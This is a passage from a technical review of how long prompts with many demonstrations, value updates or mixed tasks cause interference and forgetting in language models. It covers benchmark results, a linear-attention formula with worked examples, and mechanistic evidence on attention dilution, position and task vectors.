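|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as good at one question as at the other, so models of this type don't always show a large gap. Individual models' scores call for caution, though. GPT-5 and o1 have the same score for first values, although o1 was 100% accurate with 300 values per category and GPT-5 only 38%. o1's score of 22.0 is what a model would get if it were perfect with three values per category and scored zero with ten or more. Such a sudden collapse looks more like a failure to produce a usable answer than a gradual build-up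 of interference.

When models missed the latest value, 56.1% of their errors were older values from the same category, whereas when they missed the first value, they most often gave no value at all (50.8% of errors). Larger models were better at recalling first values, and model size accounted for 49% of the variation, but it accounted for only 6% with latest values (the sizes of the commercial models are estimates). Wang and Sun, however, tested a different set of models and found that larger ones were better at recalling latest values.

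Chattaraj and Raj attribute the advantage of early values to attention, since every later token can attend to the start of the prompt. They have no measurements from inside the models to support this, and the layout of their prompts could also explain the advantage. Each stream starts with 46 pairs, one per category, followed by the shuffled updates. A model asked for the first values can copy them from this one block. The latest values are scattered among outdated ones, typically over the last 200 or so lines, and the model has to check for each category that no later update exists. A fair comparison would also put the latest values in one block.

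### Why does recent text win in some tests and old text in others?

The label-grouping test in *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* and the replay test by Xu and colleagues suggest that, in prompts full of demonstrations, recent material often influences a model's answers more than older material does. In the update tests, older material has more influence.

One possible explanation is that the question in a task stream repeats the instruction of one block, so its wording identifies the right demonstrations and their position should not matter. In an update test, by contrast, the key matches all of its values equally well, and only their order shows which one is current.

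Part of the contradiction disappears because an old value need not be an early one. Guo and colleagues found that when a model returned an old value, it returned the most recent one more often than chance would predict. With 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors, and each time it returned one of the last two values before the current one. Wang and Sun saw the same pattern when there were few updates. A model that favours the end of the prompt, but not precisely enough, would make these errors. It could also make errors because the old values together get more attention than the current one, even if each gets less. If the current value gets three times the attention of each of nine old values, it receives only 3 ÷ 12, or a quarter, of the attention they all share.

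This does not explain the results for the first values in Chattaraj and Raj's streams. With three values per category, wrong answers to the question about the latest value came mostly from near the start of the stream. As the streams grew, the average position of the wrongly chosen values moved towards the middle. Guo and colleagues note the conflict with their results and attribute it to the different set-ups. Theirs tracked a single variable, while Chattaraj and Raj asked about 46 categories at once.

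Guo and colleagues also come closest to comparing the effects of competing values and unrelated recent material. They used conversations in which a user updates preferences for meals, music and learning, then asked Qwen2.5-7B for the current value of one preference. When the old value was repeated near the question, the model gave it in 75.5% to 94.5% of answers, even if the user had updated a different preference more recently. Without that repetition, a recent update to another preference caused about as many errors (16.5%) as old values did (16.0%). Competing values for the same preference therefore caused more errors than recent unrelated values, but only when they appeared near the question. Some of the effect came from the wording, because a model can treat the repetition as a renewed preference. Explicitly marking the old value as outdated reduced the share of old-value answers to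 25.5%.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) varied the cue instead. When every fact in a list used the same relation, "likes", the model recalled the beginning and end of the list well and the middle poorly. A random mix of relations improved recall of the middle, though the beginning and end were still recalled best. So shared cues create competition, as the explanation requires, but changing the cues did not switch the advantage from early to late facts. The study covers only Mamba, which does not use attention.

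The effect of position also depends on how full the context window is. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, placed a short passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and tested six open models. When the input filled up to half of the window, the models did best with the passage at the start or end. With longer inputs, the advantage of the start faded, while the advantage of the end stayed about the same.

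Two of these models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, were also in Chattaraj and Raj's tests, where both scored higher on first values than on latest ones. At 300 values per category, those streams hold 13,800 pairs, which probably fill more than half of the models' 128,000-token windows. Irrelevant text of that length should have removed the advantage of the start, yet the 39 models together still scored 25% on first values and 3% on latest ones. This is the best evidence that competing values have a different effect from unrelated text, but it is indirect because the two studies also used different questions and prompt layouts.

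Models also differ in how they balance early and late positions. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, repeated a token throughout prompts of shuffled text and recorded which of the token's earlier continuations each model preferred. The seven models had different mixes of preferences for early and late positions, and short episodes in the middle were the hardest to retrieve. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests why the mix can vary. It found that some attention components favour late demonstrations and others counteract this preference. When the researchers switched off the counteracting components, the model preferred whichever label came last.

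No study settles whether models forget earlier tasks as later ones arrive. The update tests replace single values, which a model can copy, and the task-stream tests never replace a rule. For a direct test, researchers would give one model streams of equal length. In some streams, the later blocks would keep the first block's instruction but replace its rule, and in others they would belong to unrelated tasks. The researchers would then ask the model for the first rule and the last.

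## Can interference be derived mathematically?

Interference can be derived mathematically for a much simplified model, a single layer of attention that can't tell tasks apart. This model predicts from the average of all the examples so far, so part of its error remains no matter how many examples each task has. The formula is exact for this model but only partly matches larger trained models.

*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) derives interference mathematically for prompts that contain T consecutive regression tasks. Each task has a hidden list of d weights, called its task vector w. Each example consists of a list of d numbers x, drawn from the same normal distribution in every task, and a label y = w · x, the weighted sum of those numbers. Each task has M examples followed by a question with no label. The prompt ends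 with a final question from one of the T tasks. The prompt contains no task names.

### What the model computes

Suppose the d inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If we multiply the first input by the label and average over many examples, we get the first weight, because the square of the first input averages 1 and its products with the other inputs average 0. The same works for every input, so the average of x times y approaches w.

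One layer of attention can do this averaging. Standard attention applies a function called softmax to its relevance scores, which makes them positive and add up to one. Linear attention skips that step and divides the raw scores by the number of positions, which makes it easier to analyse. Li and colleagues add the mask that keeps language models from attending to later text.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) analyzes a layer of linear attention trained on prompts that each hold one regression task. It proves that the layer learns to score each example by how closely its input lines up with the question's input, and then to add up the labels weighted by those scores. Li and colleagues use the learned weights from this proof. The proof covers attention without a mask, so they assume that training with a mask would lead to the same weights.

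The prediction for the question after task t is then

ŷₜ = x_q · Γ⁻¹(S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₜ) ÷ (t(M + 1))

Here x_q is the question's input and Sₛ is the sum of x times y over the M examples of task s. The divisor counts every position so far, including the questions, which makes M + 1 per task. Γ is a matrix that corrects for the spread of the inputs:

Γ = Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I) ÷ N

where Λ is the covariance of the inputs, tr(Λ) is the sum of their variances, I is the identity matrix and N is the number of examples in each training prompt. With independent inputs of variance 1 and long training prompts, Γ is the identity and drops out.

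When M is large, each Sₛ ÷ M is close to the task vector wₛ, so the model predicts with weights close to the average of w₁ to wₜ. This is correct after one task, but after two, the average counts both tasks equally even though the question belongs to the second.

Without the mask, the model would add up the evidence from all T tasks, including those after the question, so the order of the tasks could not matter. Li and colleagues prefer the masked version because order did matter in their experiments.

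### Three sources of error

The average squared error of the prediction splits into an irreducible part, a variance and a bias. The irreducible part is the error of the best possible linear rule, which is zero here because the labels follow a linear rule exactly. With Γ equal to the identity, the other two are

variance = (d + 1)M(|w₁|² + … + |wₜ|²) ÷ (t²(M + 1)²)

bias = | (w₁ + … + wₜ) × M ÷ (t(M + 1)) − wₜ |²

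The variance is the random error from seeing only a few examples, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M. The bias is the squared distance between the averaged task vector and the correct one, wₜ. As M grows, the bias approaches the squared distance between wₜ and the plain average of w₁ to wₜ, which is zero only if that average equals wₜ. Interference is the part of the bias that comes from other tasks.

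Suppose d = 5 and the two task vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.

| Prompt | M | Variance | Own weights underestimated | Other task's weights mixed in | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 1 | 1.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.750 |
| | 10 | 0.496 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.504 |
| | 100 | 0.059 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.059 |
| After one unrelated task | 1 | 0.750 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 1.375 |
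| | 10 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.207 | 0.752 |
| | 100 | 0.029 | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.529 |

With 100 examples, the variance is close to zero in both cases, but the model that has also seen another task still has nearly nine times the error of the model that has not.

At M = 1 the unrelated task helps because it doubles the divisor. One example gives a very noisy estimate of five weights, and the larger divisor shrinks both the estimate and its noise. The model learns nothing from the other task's example. Doubling the divisor alone would have given an error of 0.94, and the example adds 0.44 to that.

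For any number of mutually orthogonal tasks of length 1, the terms add up to

error = 1 + M(4 − M) ÷ (t(M + 1)²)

Each further unrelated task therefore moves the error closer to 1, the error of always answering zero. With fewer than four examples per task, the error is above 1, so adding tasks lowers it. With exactly four, the error is 1 regardless of the number of tasks. With more than four, the error is below 1, so adding tasks raises it. As the number of examples per task (M) grows, the error after t tasks approaches 1 − 1/t, which is 0.5 after two tasks and 0.8 after five, the most that can be mutually orthogonal in five dimensions.

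The values at very small M depend on the choice of divisor. Zhang and colleagues divide by M instead of M + 1, which raises the single-task error at M = 1 from 1.75 to 6. At M = 100 their error is 0.060, almost the same as in the table.

Related tasks can also help by providing data relevant to the current task. If the earlier task has the same vector as the current one, its examples serve as extra examples of the current task, and the error at M = 10 falls from 0.504 to 0.256. Otherwise, the effect depends on the angle between the two vectors. The more examples the current task has, the smaller this angle must be for the earlier task to help. The limit is 60 degrees at M = 10 and about 20 degrees at M = 100.

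### Forgetting as a change of answer

To measure forgetting, Li and colleagues ask the model the same question twice, once right after the examples of task t and once at the end of the prompt. The final answer is

Ŷₜ = x_q · Γ⁻¹(S₁ + … + S_T) ÷ (T(M + 1) + 1)

Their theorem gives the difference between the two answers:

Ŷₜ − ŷₜ = x_q · Γ⁻¹( a(S₁ + … + Sₜ) + b(Sₜ₊₁ + … + S_T) )

where b = 1 ÷ (T(M + 1) + 1) and a = b − 1 ÷ (t(M + 1)). The number a is always negative and b is always positive. In words, the later tasks gain weight in the average, and everything up to task t loses some. No information about task t disappears, which is also how Li and colleagues interpret the result.

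Forgetting, Fₜ, is the average square of this difference. For task vectors of length 1 and Γ equal to the identity, it is

Fₜ = (d + 1)M(t a² + (T − t)b²) + M² | a(w₁ + … + wₜ) + b(wₜ₊₁ + … + w_T) |²

The first term comes from noise in the examples and fades as M grows. The second approaches the squared distance between the average of the first t task vectors and the average of all T. If those averages differ, longer blocks of examples can't remove the second term.

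Fₜ measures how much the answer changed, but the new answer may be more accurate. In the five-dimensional example with two unrelated tasks and M = 1, forgetting of the first task is 0.91, almost as large as the error of always answering zero. Yet the error on that task falls from 1.75 to 1.16, because adding the second task shrinks a noisy estimate. The two measures agree better at M = 100, where forgetting is 0.52 and the error rises from 0.059 to 0.529.

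The paper contradicts itself on which later tasks cause the most forgetting. Its discussion of similarity and a summary table both say that later tasks similar to task t amplify forgetting and that orthogonal ones contribute almost nothing. A few paragraphs after that discussion, it says that misaligned later tasks cause stronger interference. The theorem supports the second claim, because the product of a and b is negative and similarity between task t and a later task therefore lowers Fₜ. With two tasks and M = 10, forgetting of the first is 0.25 if the second has the same vector, 0.66 if it is orthogonal and 1.07 if it is the exact opposite.

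The formula also contains no recency bias. At the end of the prompt, every task has the same weight regardless of its position. Early tasks still have higher forgetting scores because the model first answered them when it had fewer tasks to average. With five orthogonal tasks and many examples, forgetting is about 0.8 for the first task and 0.05 for the fourth, although both have the same final error. Li and colleagues found more forgetting of early tasks in trained transformers and attribute it to attention weights that decay with distance. In their formula, the weights shrink as the prompt gets longer but don't depend on distance.

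### Do trained transformers follow the formula?

Li and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2-style transformers trained from scratch on regression tasks. The larger one has 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. Each prompt contained five tasks, with 1 to 20 examples per task.

Some results agree with the theory. As the angle between the task vectors widened from 0 to 90 degrees, with 20 examples per task, earlier tasks went from helping later ones to hurting them. The error on the first task, which has nothing before it, fell steadily as M increased.

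On the later tasks, the error rose with M until about M = 3, then fell. Li and colleagues take this as direct confirmation that misaligned tasks add bias faster than the extra examples remove variance. But the formula predicts no peak in the worked example, where the error falls at every step from M = 1. The same is true of any two tasks with vectors of equal length, whatever the angle between them. The formula can produce a rise when one task dominates the history, such as when four copies of it are followed by an unrelated task, but the five tasks in the experiment alternated between two groups of similar tasks. The paper refers readers to its appendix for a comparison of predicted and measured errors, but the appendix doesn't contain one, and its only table of errors covers non-linear tasks.

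That table suggests a different explanation. The training followed a recipe from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), which used 20 input dimensions. The paper found that such a transformer behaves much like least squares, the method that picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. When the labels are noisy and the number of examples is close to the number of weights, least squares fits the noise, and its error on new inputs rises sharply. The transformer's error peaked in the same way near 20 examples, which is also the number of weights. If a model fits one rule to examples from several tasks, the conflicting labels would act as noise.

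The prompt holds t(M + 1) pairs of input and label by the time the model answers for task t, if each question counts as a pair. At M = 3 and t = 5, that makes 20. The table in the appendix shows the same pattern for sparse linear tasks, in which most of the weights are zero:

| Task | M at the first peak | Pairs in the prompt there | Error before the jump | Error after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
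| 2 | 9 | 20 | 0.23 (40 pairs) | no jump |
| 3 | 5 | 18 | 0.30 (36 pairs) | 0.71 (42 pairs) |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 0.32 (40 pairs) | 0.77 (48 pairs) |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 0.33 (40 pairs) | 0.85 (50 pairs) |

The peaks fall between 16 and 20 pairs, whichever task the question belongs to. Li and colleagues tested only some values of M, so the true peaks may be at slightly smaller or larger values. On this reading, the earlier tasks do cause the peak, but through a different mechanism from the one in the formula.

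The errors probably jump because the prompts became longer than any the transformer had seen in training. In the recipe from Garg and colleagues, training prompts for linear and sparse linear tasks never exceed 41 pairs. In all three tasks that show a jump, it occurs between the last prompt below that limit and the first one above it. Li and colleagues instead present the highest errors on the fifth task as confirmation that long histories of mixed tasks cause negative transfer. The errors are also rescaled so that the lowest value in the table is 0 and the highest is 1, so a score near 1 doesn't mean that the model did as badly as one that always answers zero.

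The results with small neural networks as the tasks are better evidence of interference. The recipe allows up to 101 pairs for these tasks, and the longest prompt had 100. As M rose from 1 to 19, giving every task more examples, the rescaled error on the first task fell from 0.53 to 0, while the error on the fifth and last rose gradually from 0.72 to 1. Rød and colleagues likewise found that earlier linear examples raised the error of small transformers on a quadratic rule.

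Averaging also poorly describes what a trained transformer does with a single task. For one task in 20 dimensions, the formula gives an error of 0.95 after 20 examples and 0.50 after 40. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained had errors of 0.02 and 0.0006 on the same scale. Their study included averaging x times y as a simple baseline, and it did far worse than the transformer.

### Sentiment and news topics

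Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. The prompt contained M demonstrations from SST-2, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, followed by M from AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics. A heading named each task. The model then classified either a news article, to test how earlier material affects a later task, or a film review, to test whether it can return to the earlier task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

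| M | Topics, news demonstrations only | Topics, after sentiment demonstrations | Sentiment, sentiment demonstrations only | Sentiment, after news demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6 | 58.0 | 93.4 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 94.8 | 49.6 |
| 19 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 92.2 | 53.6 |

All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test questions per cell and a standard error of about 2 points. The 15.6-point loss on topics at M = 1 is therefore real, but the 1.6-point gain at M = 19 could be chance. Of the 17.2-point recovery between M = 1 and M = 19, 6.8 points come from a fall in the baseline and 10.4 from a rise in accuracy after the sentiment demonstrations.

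The paper presents these results as what its theory predicts, but they conflict with it in two ways. In the worked example, an unrelated earlier task helps at M = 1 and does more harm as M grows, whereas in Qwen the harm was greatest at M = 1 and had gone by M = 19. The formula also treats the two tasks almost alike. With M = 10 and the question at the end, it gives an error of 0.735 on the earlier task and 0.752 on the later one. Qwen recovered fully on the later task but was still 38.6 points down on the earlier one. A recency bias could produce that difference, but an average that weights every task equally can't.

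An accuracy of 47.2% is about what guessing between the two sentiment labels would give, but labels from the wrong task could also explain it. Qwen wrote its answers freely, and a program searched them for keywords. The program would have marked "Business" or "Sport" wrong for a film review, even if Qwen could have judged the review correctly using sentiment labels. If Qwen was as accurate as before whenever it gave a sentiment label, wrong-task labels in about half of its answers would be enough to lower its accuracy from 93.4% to 47.2%.

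Other work makes this plausible. *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks* describes cases in which Llama 2 answered with the labels of the demonstrated task even though the prompt defined a different task. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters draw their answers largely from the labels in the demonstrations. When those labels were five nonsense words, the models assigned them 42% to 67% of the probability.

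However, Qwen reached 93.4% on sentiment after a single demonstration, which shows only one of the two labels, so it wasn't limited to the labels it had been shown. Li and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers, so we can't tell from their figures whether the model gave labels from another task or misjudged the sentiment. Restricting the output to "positive" and "negative" would fix only the first problem. Xu and colleagues restricted answers to the tested task's labels, and the average losses they found in task streams were far smaller.

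### A model that cannot select

The formula's attention can't pick out one task, and this is its largest difference from a real language model. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026) state in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* that when a prompt mixes several groups of examples, linear attention combines them in fixed proportions regardless of the question, while softmax attention can give more weight to the group that matches the question.

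Softmax attention doesn't always use this ability. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2025) proved that it behaves like linear attention in very long prompts whose tokens are drawn independently from one normal distribution. That result supports using the simpler linear model when a prompt has a single uniform source. A task stream is closer to a mixture, since messages to check for spam look different from film reviews. Li and colleagues argue that diverse language tasks have nearly orthogonal representations inside a model, in which case the formula would predict the most harm for them. But they don't measure this, and such distinct tasks should also be the easiest for softmax attention to keep apart.

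The regression prompts don't show which task the final question belongs to, because all tasks have the same distribution of inputs and the question is only another input, so any predictor would have to hedge. With T orthogonal tasks, the lowest expected error is 1 − 1/T, which comes from answering with the average of all the task vectors. The formula approaches this value as M grows. For the final question, the error that more examples can't remove therefore comes from the ambiguity of the prompt, and better attention would not reduce it.

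A question that directly follows its own examples is less ambiguous, because a predictor that used position could identify the latest block as the one that applies. The linear model has no information about position, so its loss in this case comes from its design.

Language models also spread their probability over several tasks' answers when a question fits all of those tasks. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B shuffled examples of several tasks, 20 of each, and then a question to which all the tasks applied, such as a pair of numbers with a plus sign between them. The models did not divide their probability evenly. This is the closest counterpart to the formula in large models, and it depends on the question leaving the task open. In Task Haystack, the prompt repeats the tested task's instruction just before the question, and GPT-4o lost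 no accuracy on average.

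## What inside the model could make long prompts fail?

Measurements inside models give the most support to attention thinning out as the text grows and to poor training coverage of some positions. These measurements come from small models on retrieval tasks, where the model only has to find a passage. Neither cause readily predicts the pattern in Task Haystack, where the accuracy loss grew with the number of demonstrations per task but hardly changed with the number of tasks. Other possible causes are blending of task representations, a bias towards certain labels, and too little training on such prompts.

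### Attention spread too thin

Softmax turns an attention layer's scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 higher than each of n others. Its weight is

weight = e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + n)

If a relevant token's attention score is 8 higher than that of every other token, softmax gives it a weight of 0.75 among 1,000 other tokens and 0.09 among 30,000, since e⁸ is about 2,981. Its score is the same in both cases, and its weight falls only because there are more other tokens, an effect called attention dilution.

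A higher score can make up for the lost weight. Among 30,000 tokens, a lead of 11.4 would bring the weight back to 0.75. When a text becomes n times longer, the lead has to grow by ln n, which is 0.7 for a text twice as long and 3.4 for one 30 times longer. A model could therefore keep its focus in very long texts with modest increases in the lead, if training produced them.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, looked for such sharpening in models with 345 million parameters, trained on texts of 8,192 tokens. They measured the entropy of attention, which is low when attention falls on few tokens and high when it spreads over many. In a model with ordinary attention, average entropy rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 85 tokens to one over about 1,180. Accuracy on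 a needle test was 100% at 8,000 tokens, 75% at 32,000 and zero at 128,000.

They then multiplied the scores by a factor that grows with position beyond the training length:

factor = 1 + 0.1 × ln(position ÷ 8,192)

At 32,768 tokens the factor is 1.14, which raises a lead of 8 to 9.1. Fully offsetting dilution would take a lead of 9.4, and the factor offsets it fully only for tokens that start with a lead of 10. Still, the change halved the growth in entropy and largely restored needle accuracy at 32,000 tokens without retraining. The model had not learned to sharpen its attention in texts longer than those it was trained on. Models trained on 128,000-token texts may learn to do so within that length, but this experiment did not test that.

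A model's attention can stay narrow as the prompt grows but focus on the wrong text. Hu and colleagues also tested Native Sparse Attention, which selects a fixed number of text blocks and attends to those in detail. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, its attention entropy changed by only 0.22, but its needle accuracy fell from 89% to 25%. The share of cases in which any layer ranked the needle's block first also fell, from 29% to 6%.

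Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 600 million weights to name the document that answers a question. Each training prompt held 256 documents, and the test prompts held up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. They directly measured how much of the attention output came from the right document at the layer where the model settles on its answer.

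| Documents in the prompt | Share of output from the right document | Accuracy | Accuracy with scores scaled to length | Accuracy of a separate search model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 33.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 16.5% | 20.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so material from other documents had replaced material from the right one. Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents recovered much of the accuracy, which is good evidence that dilution caused part of the accuracy loss.

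The search model's results limit how large that part can be. The model compares the question with each document separately, so the documents don't compete for attention, but its accuracy still fell to 20.2%. Most of the decline therefore comes from having to choose among more, and often similar, documents. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, only slightly below the search model, though Gollapudi and colleagues treat this as another case of the collapse. They also found that the right document's score fell as the prompt grew, whereas the simple formula holds it constant.

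If dilution explained the failures in task streams, adding tasks should do harm and adding shots should not, but the Task Haystack results don't match this prediction. In a stream of 16 equal blocks, the tested task's share of the text is the same at any number of shots. If each of its tokens has an attention score 3 higher than the tokens of other tasks, the tested task gets e³ ÷ (e³ + 15), or 57% of the attention, with either one or eight demonstrations per class. With the same lead, it gets 74% in a stream of 8 tasks and 24% in a stream of 64.

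Xu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The loss in accuracy grew with the number of demonstrations per class and hardly at all with the number of tasks. This doesn't rule out dilution, because the models had little accuracy to lose with only two demonstrations per class. But if dilution is the cause, the lead of the relevant tokens must shrink as the stream gets longer, as the right document's score did in the retrieval test.

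*FocuSFT* (2026) uses "dilution" more broadly, to include the attention that the first few tokens of a prompt receive. Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant, and the excess goes to the opening tokens, which every later position can see. The restricted-attention test by Bertsch and colleagues needed the first block because of these "attention sinks." Sinks also take weight in short prompts, so they can't by themselves explain a loss that grows with length.

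### Positions that training rarely covered

Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models use information at the start or end of a long prompt more reliably than information in the middle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this U-shaped pattern a direct consequence of dilution combined with positional biases. Dilution can't explain the shape, because a relevant token competes with the same number of other tokens wherever it appears, so the shape must come from how a model handles position. Bertsch and colleagues note that the later models they tested mostly retrieve well from the middle, so the problem is less general than it was.

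Position effects probably arise partly because long distances between tokens are rare in training. A text of 32,768 tokens contains 32,668 pairs of tokens 100 apart, but only 768 pairs 32,000 apart. Even if every training text filled a window of that length, the model would see about 43 times fewer pairs at the longer distance. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that this shortage of long-distance pairs can make a model's usable window shorter than its advertised one.

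Distances that never occur in training cause sharper failures. Many models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key vectors, which produce the attention scores. Each pair turns by an angle proportional to the position, some pairs quickly and others slowly. A pair that needs 40,000 tokens for a full turn covers 74 degrees in a training text of 8,192 tokens. At 16,000 tokens it reaches angles that never occurred in training.

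Hu and colleagues trained a model with ordinary attention and this encoding. It found the needle in all 100 tests at 8,000 tokens and in none at 16,000. They then applied YaRN, which slows some of the rotations and also sharpens attention. With the same weights, the model scored 99% at 16,000 tokens and 44% at 128,000. YaRN makes both changes at once, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

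Models without a position signal can also fail on long prompts, because they can still learn positions. Hu and colleagues trained a block-selecting model with no position encoding on short texts and tested it after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. The additional training made a token's absolute position easier to read from the model's vectors. It also raised accuracy on three retrieval tasks from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8,000 tokens, but lowered it from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000.

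The prompts in Task Haystack fit within the models' context windows, so for most of those models the problem is plausibly distances that were rare in training, not ones that never appeared. If position alone caused the failures, a task would fail when its block of demonstrations was far from the question and pass when it was close. Repeating the block next to the question did recover part of the lost accuracy, but position can't explain why Mistral-7B failed on some tasks in all five task orders.

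### Working out which task applies

A model that reaches the right block still has to use it as an instruction for the new input. Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head for this step. (A layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, and each is a head.)

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's probability. At the final "Topic:" of the headline prompt, the head would attend to the labels that followed earlier uses of "Topic:". If every task in a stream used the same marker before its answers, the labels from all the tasks would match equally well.

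A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes how Todd and colleagues demonstrated this. They added up the outputs of a few heads on prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow" and inserted the sum while the model processed "good:" with no examples. The model answered "bad".

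Olsson and colleagues had earlier credited ICL to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to seven billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the labels in prompts of ten demonstrations, which destroys the information about the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts:

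score = P(correct answer with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer without the replacement)

Next they disabled the top heads of each kind. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially. Disabling the induction heads reduced it about as much as disabling random heads, at least in models with more than a billion weights and as long as heads that do both jobs stayed on. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th token of a text, and on that measure induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in most of the models. All of these results come from short prompts with a single task, so they identify heads worth examining in a stream but don't show how those heads behave there.

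A model can choose the right task but the wrong content, or the reverse. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) transplanted head outputs between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. Outputs from function-vector heads made the model give the same word in another language, while outputs from heads that copy meanings made it give a different word in the same language. In a stream, the equivalent errors would be applying another block's rule to the right input, and applying the right rule but using the wrong demonstrations.

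Several tasks in one prompt could blend if a single representation has to represent all of them. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* measured this in Llama 3 8B using task vectors, which are the model's internal state at the last token before the answer. With an equal mix of demonstrations from three tasks, the vector lay near the centre of the three single-task vectors. With two tasks, it lay roughly on the line between the two single-task vectors, at a point that matched the mix of demonstrations. The paper plotted the vectors along only two directions, chosen to separate the tasks, so the plot could miss other differences.

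The researchers also built a blend by hand, λ × (vector of task 1) + (1 − λ) × (vector of task 2), and inserted it into prompts without demonstrations. The model gave probability to both tasks' answers, but it gave more to irrelevant answers than it did with real mixed demonstrations, and the split followed λ less closely, so blended vectors are only part of the mechanism. The model usually settles on one task after the first token of an answer, so blending would matter most for one-token labels, the kind Task Haystack scores.

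The larger Qwen-1.5 models reproduced the proportions in the prompt more accurately than the smaller ones. The study didn't test whether repeating an instruction, as Task Haystack does, shifts the representation towards one task.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a circuit that could cause blending. In models trained on sequences from random processes, this circuit attends broadly over the whole sequence and averages the information into a task vector. If a sequence came from several processes, the average would mix them, much as linear attention does in the theory of Li, Ding and Hu. This is an inference, because each sequence in the study came from one process.

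Other measurements are evidence against the idea that the model keeps a running average that later tasks gradually overwrite. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted internal states from Google's Gemma 3 models at different tokens of prompts with up to 32 demonstrations. States from the token just before an answer could make a model perform the task without any demonstrations. States from most other tokens could not, although a simple classifier could still identify the task from them. When one answer required several subtasks in turn, the state before the answer mostly represented the first subtask, and the model formed a representation of the next one shortly before it was needed.

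If the same holds in a stream, the model rebuilds the task representation when the question arrives. Long prompts would then fail because the model doesn't gather the right evidence at that moment, and an error there would hurt accuracy a lot. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which inserting one task's vector into a prompt that demonstrated another task made models mostly perform the inserted one.

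Anyone who repeats these measurements in long prompts will need a control for length. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) used random text as a control in 12 models and found that most of the distortion that demonstrations appeared to cause in the models' internal representations came from the longer prompt. The part that depended on the demonstrations carried useful information about the task.

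### Labels that become more probable

A label can gain probability because it appeared often or recently in the prompt, regardless of the input. This bias works like a multiplier on the odds. Suppose the demonstrations alone would lead a model to give a film review a 70% chance of being positive and 30% of being negative. If the bias triples the odds of "negative", the chance of "positive" falls to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9), or 44%, and the model's answer changes to "negative". Most errors should be wrong predictions of the favoured label, and they should be most common on borderline inputs.

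The best evidence comes from single-task prompts. Mistral-7B failed on early labels when demonstrations were in label order, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* exposed a preference for the last label by disabling attention components. But how often a task or label appears doesn't fully determine what a model favors. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, GPT-3.5 strongly favored naming a country's capital over naming its continent or writing its name in uppercase, although the prompt had the same number of examples of each.

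Task Haystack gives every label of a task the same number of demonstrations, so a frequency bias could come only from other tasks' blocks, for instance if many tasks used the labels "yes" and "no". A recency bias could still favour the labels of the last few demonstrations. Xu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that streams shift label preferences. An easy first check would be to compare how often a model picks each label with and without the stream.

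### What training prepares a model for

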